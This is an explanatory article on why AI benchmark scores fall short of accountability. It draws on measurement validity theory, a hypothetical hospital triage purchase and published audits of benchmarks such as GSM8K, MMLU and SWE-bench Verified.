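# Why AI benchmark scores fall short of accountability, and what audits of benchmarks have found

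## What a benchmark score says and what accountability asks

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, called items, together with a metric, which a community uses to compare AI systems. A grader (an answer key, a software test, a person or another model) marks each response right or wrong, and the metric turns these marks into a number, such as the share correct. Developers publish these numbers when they release a model, and buyers, regulators and the public often read them as a measure of its quality. Before anyone ranked learning algorithms this way, buyers ran benchmark programs on rival computers to choose a machine, as Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*.

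Accountability is the duty of an actor, such as a company, a hospital or an official, to explain its conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Software cannot owe anybody an explanation, so a demand for "accountable AI" is a demand on the people who build, sell and use it. A benchmark score can supply some of what they need to explain their conduct, but how much depends on how the score is produced.

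### From a concept to a number

GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from OpenAI, is a convenient example because it is easy to understand. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them, and a problem was included only if the two answers matched. In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a girl called Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. The answer is 48 plus 24, or 72.

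The concept is the ability or property that a benchmark's makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, separate GSM8K's concept, "multi-step mathematical reasoning", from its task, which is giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and from its metric, which is exact match. Exact match gives one point if the model's final answer equals the answer in the key and nothing otherwise. For $n$ items, with model answers $\hat{y}_i$ and key answers $y_i$, the score is

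$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i].$$

A model that answers 72 to the problem about Natalia's clips gets the point, however it reached that answer. Cobbe and colleagues used the same rule to label solutions for training, and observed that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. So even when nobody disputes the sums, the score counts only correct answers, although the test is meant to measure reasoning.

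The score also depends on how the model produces its answers. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to write out its working, it solved 20.6% of the problems, compared with 5.2% when they trained it to answer directly. In another experiment, they generated 100 solutions to each problem and had a second model choose the best, which helped about as much as making the original model thirty times larger. These models and scores are old, but anyone comparing two published scores still needs to know the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and software around the model.

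A modest reading of a benchmark score is that it estimates how the model would do on new items from the same source. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), this estimate is fair if the model was built without access to the test items, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. More items make the estimate more precise. On 1,000 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or just under one percentage point, which gives a 95% range of roughly 88% to 92%. A reader who sees only "90%" cannot work out this range, and of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

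"This model can reason mathematically" is a much larger claim than a benchmark score, and it needs more support. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an inference as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measured performance $M$ of a set of models $F$, together with assumptions $A$, yields the inference $I$. They state the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. Most of the problems with benchmarks are in the assumptions $A$, which people seldom write down.

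### Validity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem decades earlier because they too wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) built on the work of an American Psychological Association committee that had set out to specify what testers should investigate before publishing a test. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some testers don't need a construct. For example, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the score on a block test predicts something the employer does care about. But a tester who says that a test measures anxiety or intelligence, and has no fully adequate measure to check it against, has to defend that interpretation with several kinds of evidence.

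Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the concept. Four kinds of evidence come up constantly in the literature on benchmarks:

- Content validity: the items are a representative sample of everything the concept covers.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast later results that matter.
- Convergent validity: different tests of the same concept agree closely.
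- Discriminant validity: tests of different concepts agree less.

The last two come from Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), which showed that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests meant to measure something else. Their classic example was a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48, so the data gave no reason to think the test measured a separate ability.

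In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test's scores, not of the test itself. Whether an interpretation holds for other groups and settings is always open to checking. Messick named two standing threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the concept, or something irrelevant may affect the scores, as when difficult prose lowers poor readers' scores on a test of subject knowledge, or when some test-takers already know the passage. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of validity. Critics reply that this confuses what a score means with whether anyone should use it, though a hospital choosing software has to settle both questions.

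### An actor and a forum

The standard account of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given European agency was accountable at all, since the term had come to stand for almost anything good in government. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must tell the forum what it did and why. The forum can then question that explanation and judge it, and there may be consequences for the actor.

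Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, disagreeing with scholars who thought reporting and debate were enough. He argues that the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from providing information voluntarily. The consequences need not be legal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure. Transparency falls short of accountability on this definition, because an organisation can publish everything it has without any particular forum examining it.

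A benchmark score on a company's website falls short of that definition. It gives the public some information about a product, but the company usually picked the test itself and has explained none of its decisions, and no reader has the standing to demand an answer. The same score could help hold the company accountable if a regulator required it, asked how the company obtained it and could withhold approval.

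Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, turn Bovens's relationship into questions about any AI system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The first is often the hardest to answer because so many people contribute to an outcome that responsibility for it becomes hard to place, a problem they call "many hands". *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the affected public as a third party, alongside the developers and operators who act and the regulators who serve as the forum. Researchers still use this model, but it doesn't describe what usually happens. As *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) observes, those asked for an account may comply, bargain, deflect or refuse.

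The word "audit" has two meanings here. A benchmark audit, such as the review by Bean and colleagues, examines a test's items, grading, documentation or validity. A system audit examines an AI system, and the organisation behind it, against stated duties or standards. It might involve analysing the system's outputs for unfair discrimination, or reviewing the kinds of records described in *Accountability Capture* (2025), which cover an organisation's internal processes, its technical logs and what people do on its service. An auditor who only confirmed every answer in the GSM8K answer key would learn nothing about how any company behaves.

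### A hospital considers a triage assistant

A quality measure is crude when it gives one aggregate number from a fixed test without stating the population, the setting, the uncertainty or the consequences of errors. Such a number is hard to act on, but it still has uses. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) severely criticize medical benchmarks in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, but still expect them to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce results.

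Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an assistant that reads the notes on each patient arriving in the emergency department and proposes how urgently a doctor should see them. The vendor advertises that the underlying model scored 95% on medical licensing questions. Companies do promote such products this way. In *Benchmark bickering*, the epidemiologist Kucharski recalls that the medical AI company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the United States Medical Licensing Examination in summer 2025, and wonders whether people would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if the tool had done badly.

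The hospital learns from the 95% score that the model picked the right answer to most of a set of exam questions in some test setup. It can compare rival products on this measure if they were given the same test under the same conditions. It can also rule out gross ignorance of textbook medicine.

A benchmark score does not show which patients a medical AI assistant will serve well. Alaa and colleagues point out that MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark that medical AI papers use most, specifies no disease, population or demographic group. An average score can also hide large differences between types of cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven 2025 models on the records of 39,375 past cases from one Greek hospital. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of them at sending patients to the right clinic, scored 0.87 for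 ophthalmology and 0.02 for orthopaedics on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hospital did not record ethnicity, so the researchers could not check for differences between ethnic groups. A newer study, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models but tested them on 50 written urology cases, in Chinese.

The hospital also doesn't learn from the score which errors to expect. Undertriage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, can delay treatment for a life-threatening illness. Overtriage takes staff away from sicker people and adds to crowding, as *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) explains. Suppose two assistants each misjudge 100 patients in 1,000, so both are 90% accurate. One undertriages 10 and overtriages 90, and the other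 does the reverse. If the hospital counts each case of overtriage as one unit of harm and each case of undertriage as ten, the first assistant's errors total 190 units and the second's total 910.

Real models differ in this way. In the Greek data, the instant version of GPT-5 flagged fewer than a quarter of the patients doctors had admitted. Qwen 3 flagged about 79% of them, but also about 43% of the patients doctors had not admitted. Nedos and colleagues took the doctors' decisions as correct and did not follow the patients up, so these are disagreements with doctors rather than proven harms, though they would still matter a great deal to anyone running a ward.

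Exam knowledge may not carry over to real clinical notes at all. Alaa and colleagues matched MedQA questions to real cases involving the same drug or diagnosis at an academic medical centre. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but 28% of the real cases. It got 29% of the cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted success on the case. Llama 3 did worse on the exam, at 54%, but better on the cases, at 48%. This was a small check on models that are now old, and GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, so the figures don't show how current products would perform. But because the ranking reversed, a hospital has good reason to run the same check on any product it plans to buy.

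Exam benchmarks test the model alone, but in the department a nurse will see its suggestions and may follow them, override them or stop reading them after repeated false alarms. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at Berkeley, and colleagues also argue that exam benchmarks draw on physicians' knowledge and poorly represent what nurses and other staff know, as Science News reported in *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* (2025).

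A better test could fill many of these gaps. The hospital could insist on results from its own patients, with its own nurses at the triage desk and undertriage and overtriage counted separately. But no test would determine who is accountable if the assistant sends a man with a heart attack back to the waiting room. The model's developer, the vendor, the manager who signed the contract and the nurse on duty would all have contributed. The man's family needs one of them to have a duty to explain what happened, and a forum that can act on the explanation.

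The vendor's 95% reaches the hospital at the end of a chain:

concept → items → grading → score → ranking → claim → decision

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to use an AI product with patients, and the product's brochure cites a medical benchmark score. The benchmark's designers chose exam questions as a measure of medical competence. A grader marked the model's answers against a key, which may contain mistakes, and the marks were averaged into a score. The score was then compared with those of other models on a leaderboard, and a marketing department turned the model's position into a claim about quality. People made choices at every step, but hardly any of those choices are visible to the hospital in the brochure.

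## How a broad concept becomes a narrow test

No benchmark can include every question that bears on "language understanding" or "reasoning", so its designers pick some and give the result a name that usually covers much more than the questions do. Raji and colleagues made the best-known argument against taking these names at face value. Other researchers have since examined hundreds of benchmarks to see how their designers got from the concept to the questions.

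### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues took their title from a 1974 Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an odd assortment, including one for carrots and one for things found on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of general ability have the same problem, because a limited assortment of tasks is presented as covering everything.

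Their argument starts from the premise that every dataset is specific, finite and contextual, because particular people collected particular items in a particular place. One of their two main examples is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used to compare image-recognition programs. Its creators took its categories almost entirely from WordNet, an English word database that researchers in another field had made for another purpose, and the labels range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the photographs in the 2011 version came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Pictures gathered with Hindi search terms would have looked very different, even for everyday words like "spice".

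The other example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Its creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. Most of the eight or nine remaining tasks involve classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. The creators did not choose them to cover the skills that understanding a language requires, and none tests pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on context. GLUE also mixes knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no natural limit, so it is hard to know what a combined score measures.

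The next premise is that people read the scores as measures of general ability. ImageNet's creators described it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and GLUE has "general" in its name. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and called this an "important milestone toward general AI". Averaging scores over tasks also encourages this reading. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but that somebody about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. An average of the two accuracies wouldn't show whether either classifier was accurate enough for its use, and a mushroom picker who relied on it could be poisoned.

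The benchmark's items cover a small, local part of the concept, but people draw conclusions about all of it.

A benchmark can be finite and still measure a general ability. Pollsters can estimate the opinions of millions by interviewing a thousand people because they know what population they are sampling from. The more serious problem with GLUE is that nobody had defined the population of language-understanding tasks or drawn a sample from it. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tests would not fix this kind of benchmark. They are right about claims to complete generality, but each new kind of test can expose a new kind of failure, so doing well on many very different tests can still support a more modest claim of breadth.

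"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" does not deny that benchmarks are useful, and it calls developing effective ones critical to progress. It accepts that GLUE can show whether a model generalizes across the tasks in GLUE. It contrasts GLUE with the speech-recognition and machine-translation competitions that developed in the 1980s with sponsorship from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Those competitions tested programs on narrow, practical tasks, and the frequent scores let researchers check an idea every hour instead of twice a year. For broader abilities, the paper recommends other methods, such as systematically designed test suites, error analysis, separate results for different groups of people, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes. Its criticism is of what people take a score to mean, so it is compatible with the computer scientist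 Moritz Hardt's defence of benchmarks, that rankings can be reliable even where scores are not.

### How 445 papers define and test their concepts

The review by Bean and colleagues comes closest to showing how common the problem is, which two famous examples cannot do. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed those to 522. On a sample of 50 that a person had also sorted, it wrongly excluded one of the nine articles that belonged in the review. A team of 29 experts then read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

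The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. To check how much the answers depended on the reader, a second expert independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Bean and colleagues report the agreement between the two as a kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. With $P$ as the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed and $k$ as the number of possible answers, it is

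$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

| Finding | Result | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The paper defines its concept | 78.2% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
| The designers chose at least some items for convenience | 39.3% | 0.12 |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given |
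| The paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| The paper's claims fit its own definition | 435 papers yes, 18 no | 0.85 |

If 78.2% of papers define their concept and 52.2% of those definitions are widely agreed, only about 41% of the papers have a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) often target concepts like "harmlessness" that have no settled meaning. Most of the concepts (61.2%) also have several parts. For example, the ability to act as an agent might combine recognizing what a user intends with producing output in the right format, and readers cannot tell from a single score which of the two went wrong.

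Benchmark tasks are often unlike anything a person would use a model for. Some benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query from a request in plain English. Far more (40.7%) use at least some constructed tasks, such as reading invented conversations and answering questions about what each speaker believes. Many benchmarks (42.6%) also reuse items from existing ones.

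Questions chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on a benchmark that reuses AIME questions is poor evidence of how well a model handles more difficult numbers.

The evidence of validity is also weaker than it first appears. Only 23 papers in the review compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, which is the comparison a hospital would most like to see. The review reports that 31.2% of papers make such a comparison, but that figure consists mostly of 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic already.

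Disagreement between reviewers makes some of these percentages uncertain. The average kappa over all 30 questions that the second reviewers answered was 0.524, which is moderate, but agreement was much worse on several of the most important questions. The two reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its concept only 53.7% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, that gives a kappa of $2 \times 0.537 - 1 = 0.07$, barely better than chance. Perhaps the definitions were too vague for experts to tell whether they counted, or the question itself may have been unclear. Either way, another panel might have reached a figure quite different from 78.2%.

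The review also covers only what the papers report, so a team that validated its benchmark carefully but left that out of the paper would count as having offered no evidence. Because the sample comes from academic conferences, it misses benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are very influential.

The most reliable result in the table is rather favourable to benchmark designers. Reviewers nearly always found that a paper's claims matched the scope of its own definition, and they nearly always agreed with each other. In 253 papers, the authors said they were testing only part of the concept they had defined. These results are compatible with the argument of Raji and colleagues, since a sweeping definition permits sweeping claims. But they suggest that much of the exaggeration happens after publication, when other people repeat the benchmark's name without the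 qualifications.

Bean and colleagues consider the problem set GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more doubtful when people treat its results as a measure of logical reasoning. GSM8K's creators said that the difficulty came from a combination of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

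### Well-documented tests and missing items

In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) drew up 46 criteria for assessing benchmarks, based on the research literature and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two team members scored each of 24 benchmarks on every criterion, giving 15 points for meeting it fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it and 0 for not addressing it. These counts come from the preprint, and the abstract of the conference version gives different ones.

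On a scale where 10 counted as reasonably good, the benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation, which covers things like working code and access to the test data. Only three of the 24 benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for reproducing all the results in the original paper. Four had a script for some of the results, and 17 had none. Fourteen benchmarks came with neither repeated tests of the same model nor any estimate of statistical uncertainty, so their users could not tell a real difference between two models from noise.

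MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects, scored lowest, at 5.5. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, scored 11.0. At the time, companies were reporting results on both when they announced models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality. These findings describe benchmarks as they stood in 2024, and many of the faults, such as missing documentation or no contact person, are easy to fix.

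A high mark from Reuel and colleagues does not mean that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. On one criterion, designers earn points for describing how they turned their concept into a task, whether or not they did it well. Reuel and colleagues did not try to judge construct validity, which they say would take experts in each subject. They also weighted every criterion equally, so a benchmark could gain points for clear code comments even if its questions missed most of the concept.

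Finding what a benchmark leaves out requires looking at its items. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for doing this, covering about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A user types in a use, such as writing a function in Python, and the tool returns the items that seem closest. The researchers changed one detail of the use at a time and measured the share of returned items that were relevant. For writing functions, the share was 0.867 in Python, 0.741 in C++, 0.286 in Java and 0.100 in Go. A company whose engineers write Go would therefore learn very little from a "coding" score based on this pool. The differences were smaller in creative writing, where the share fell from 0.759 for fantasy stories to 0.517 for historical fiction.

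The relevance judgments came from another model, GPT-5 mini, so the exact shares are uncertain. When ten language-processing practitioners rated items from other searches, their average ratings were close to the model's for most types of query, but their ratings of individual items often differed from the model's and from one another's. Still, the judgments alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between Python and Go. Diddee and colleagues found the same pattern with a simpler search method that only matches words.

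### Whose version of the concept

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticize benchmarks. The paper, by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sorts the criticisms into nine overlapping groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming.

In one of their examples, a program seemed to detect collapsed lungs very accurately from chest X-rays. It had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. After researchers removed the images with drains, its performance dropped by more than 20%. Such a program would be of little use for the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not yet been treated.

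The review also describes a study that compared the clinical tasks for which medical practitioners wanted AI with the benchmarks available for clinical AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet the practitioners' needs, and the tasks they requested most urgently had no benchmarks. The source of test material may be part of the reason. Another study in the review found that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains.

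The number 110 is less impressive than it sounds, though, because Eriksson and colleagues started from the paper by Raji and colleagues and followed citations outward, looking for work that mainly criticizes benchmarks. This method is good for finding the range of complaints, but it will turn up a lot of work that agrees with the starting paper. It cannot show what share of benchmarks has any given fault.

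If a concept has several reasonable meanings, somebody has to choose one, and some people have much more influence over the choice than others. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that this makes benchmarks a form of power as well as measurement. One of their examples is RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark that relies on an automated classifier, Perspective API, to decide which outputs count as toxic. As other researchers adopted the benchmark, "toxicity" in a large body of work came to mean whatever this classifier flagged, including its mistakes and biases.

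They organize the harms using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, and find four of its five forms in benchmarking:

- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise scores on tests whose terms they didn't set, and large companies are best placed to profit from the results.
- Marginalization: people without enough computing power, or who work on less widely supported languages, get little recognition.
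- Powerlessness: users have to take scores on trust because they cannot check or challenge them.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's idea of a good answer passes for a neutral standard.

Branford and Kraft call the result an "avoidable structural injustice", meaning that it arises from many people's ordinary behaviour, and that some powerful organizations could change it but have not. They do not accuse most researchers of bad intentions.

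Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often these harms occur. They are also too quick to conclude that a lack of published validity evidence, such as Bean and colleagues found, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A test can measure its concept well even if nobody has checked. Their point about who chooses the definition is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. If a few well-funded laboratories decide what "safe" or "toxic" means, everyone else who uses the scores also adopts those definitions.

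### Defining the concept before writing the items

One proposed fix is to state exactly what the concept means before writing any test items. Jacobs and Wallach brought this idea from the social sciences to research on algorithmic fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). A researcher studying socioeconomic status, for example, can observe people's incomes but not their status, and has to assume some relationship between the two. Stating that assumption lets other people find where the measure doesn't match the concept.

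In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. They adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The top level is the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a term. The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to something observable. The third consists of the measurement instruments, such as instructions for graders and scoring rules, and the fourth consists of the measurements themselves.

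Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to the instruments for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks of stereotyping, defined a stereotype only in general terms and relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding. Some might have counted a true generalization about a group as a stereotype, while others might not have. Mathematics benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. People describe both MATH and FrontierMath as tests of mathematical reasoning, but MATH is about "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath is about AI's potential contributions to mathematical research.

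Their main worked example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces.

The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what demeaning means. To narrow it, the company might begin by choosing three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might then adopt a definition from earlier research, which includes text that has dehumanizing associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too vague for two readers to apply the same way, so the company looks to fields such as social psychology and sociolinguistics for specific patterns of language. These could include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, calling for a group to be treated like animals, and describing its members as having the qualities of an object.

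**Say what to count.** Each pattern becomes an indicator, which is a variable that somebody can record. If $x_{ij}$ is the number of times that pattern $j$ occurs in output $i$, and there are $m$ patterns, then the amount of demeaning text in that output is

$$D_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{ij}.$$

An output that calls older employees "dead wood" and later compares them to a disease would score 2. The formula treats every pattern as equally bad, so two mild remarks count for more than one vicious one. Someone who disagrees with that choice could propose weights, which would make the disagreement specific.

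To build the instruments, the company has to decide who will do the counting. Sociolinguists know how to recognize the patterns, members of the three groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. The people it picks will need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find out where they disagree.

To collect the measurements, the company has to choose which chatbot outputs the counters will read, and that choice limits what the result can mean. The company should specify a population, such as all replies to customers in a given month, and a method of sampling from it. Using outputs that engineers provoked with hostile prompts would measure something different. Adding up $D_i$ gives the total for the sample. To compare two chatbots, the company would also need to divide each total by the number of outputs, because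 otherwise the chatbot with more outputs would tend to look worse.

To challenge the result, Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity to examine, including the four common in the benchmark literature. Some checks need only a knowledgeable reader. A colleague might notice that the patterns leave out common slurs, and a person with a disability might object that they miss the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". An outside audit might find a software bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. Other checks compare the scores with different measures, for example to make sure the test is not just detecting hostile language in general. The company should also consider how people will use the scores. If it uses them to suppress text, it could block a disabled user who wants help writing about their own experience of abuse.

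This order lets people who cannot read code take part in the argument. For a disability organization, a list of patterns is much easier to dispute than a classifier. This partly answers Branford and Kraft's complaint, although the company still decides whom to consult and whether to listen.

Even concepts that sound technical involve such choices. Developers and copyright holders both care about how much a model repeats its training data word for word. To measure this, somebody has to decide how long a repeated passage must be to count. Wallach and colleagues ask whether the minimum should be 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50, and whether a translation counts as a copy. Two honest teams could answer differently and report very different rates for the same model.

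A careful definition also narrows what the company can claim. It could report how often its chatbot demeans three groups in a handful of specified ways, in one population of conversations, but it would have no basis for advertising the chatbot as "respectful". This is a drawback for marketing, and it may be one reason that broad names and loose definitions persist.

Wallach and colleagues also respond to people who doubt that the effort is worthwhile. They argue that evaluations that "more or less" work are no longer good enough, even if everyone already uses them, because so many people rely on AI systems. Some doubters say they already check their instruments against labelled data, but Wallach and colleagues reply that this helps only if the labels are valid. They agree that adopting the framework would be a lot of work.

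*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) applies the same first step to unfairness. It treats feasibility as a criterion of good measurement alongside validity, because time and money are limited and evaluators can take on only so much work. A small team comparing two drafts of a model may reasonably decide that a rough test is enough. Wallach and colleagues suggest a higher standard of evidence where the stakes are higher. They support their framework with reasoning and examples, but do not test whether benchmarks built this way predict a system's behaviour in use any better than ordinary benchmarks do.

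## How wrong answer keys, faulty graders and leaked answers distort scores

A company can carefully define what it wants to measure, choose good test items and still publish a misleading score. Grading mistakes can push the score up or down, and a model that has already seen the answers will score higher than it should.

### Errors in the answer key

The simplest fault is a wrong answer in the key. In 2024, a team led by Aryo Gema re-annotated questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU and found errors in 6.49% of them (recounted in Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*). The corrected set is called MMLU-Redux. Some of the errors were unclear questions, but suppose for simplicity that the key was wrong every time.

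Let $e$ be the share of items with a wrong key, $a$ the share of sound items that a model gets right, and $g$ the share of wrongly keyed items on which the model happens to give the key's wrong answer. Then

$$\text{score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,g.$$

With $e = 0.065$, a model that knew every answer would score 93.5%. Errors in the key hardly mattered when models got half the questions wrong, but they matter a lot near the top. A model that gets 95% of the sound questions right loses less than 5 points through its own mistakes and up to 6.5 points through mistakes in the key, so most of its recorded failures may come from the key. A model could score above 93.5% only by reproducing some of the key's wrong answers, so such a score would be a bad sign.

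### How a coding benchmark grades a fix

There are many ways to write a working program, so coding benchmarks usually run tests instead of comparing answers with a key. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts with a real bug report or request. A developer on the project had already dealt with it and written tests to confirm that the change worked. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. It has to write a change to the code, called a patch, without seeing the developer's fix or the tests.

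The grader then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second set, called regression tests, passed before the fix and should still pass. They check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model gets the point only if every test passes.

The developer wrote those tests to check one fix, without knowing they would later be used to grade other people's fixes. A test that checks for a detail that isn't in the report will reject correct patches, and one that checks too little will accept wrong ones.

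In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the bad tasks from SWE-bench. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes valid fixes that could fail because of how the test environment was set up. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 93 paid professional developers screened the tasks. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies treated it as the standard measure of coding ability for about eighteen months.

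### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. OpenAI published the results on February 23 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

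The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests were too strict and enforced details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One over-strict case comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. It includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the parts of a Python program. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to mark a value as text, a number or something else, and asked for the diagram to show `a : String`. The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name, though the user's report never mentions it. If a model fixes the diagram perfectly but names its own function `read_type_hint`, the test file crashes while loading,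 and the model fails before any test checks a diagram.

A case from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the other main fault. A developer had fixed three reported problems with one function in a single change. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The percentages convert easily into tasks. Since 59.4% of 138 is about 82, flawed tasks made up at least 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could fairly pass any of them, the highest fair score would be

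$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%.$$

There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* attributes the best reported score at the time, 80.9%, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On this reading, the leading model was within about 14 tasks of the maximum, and the slowdown was little guide to whether models were still improving.

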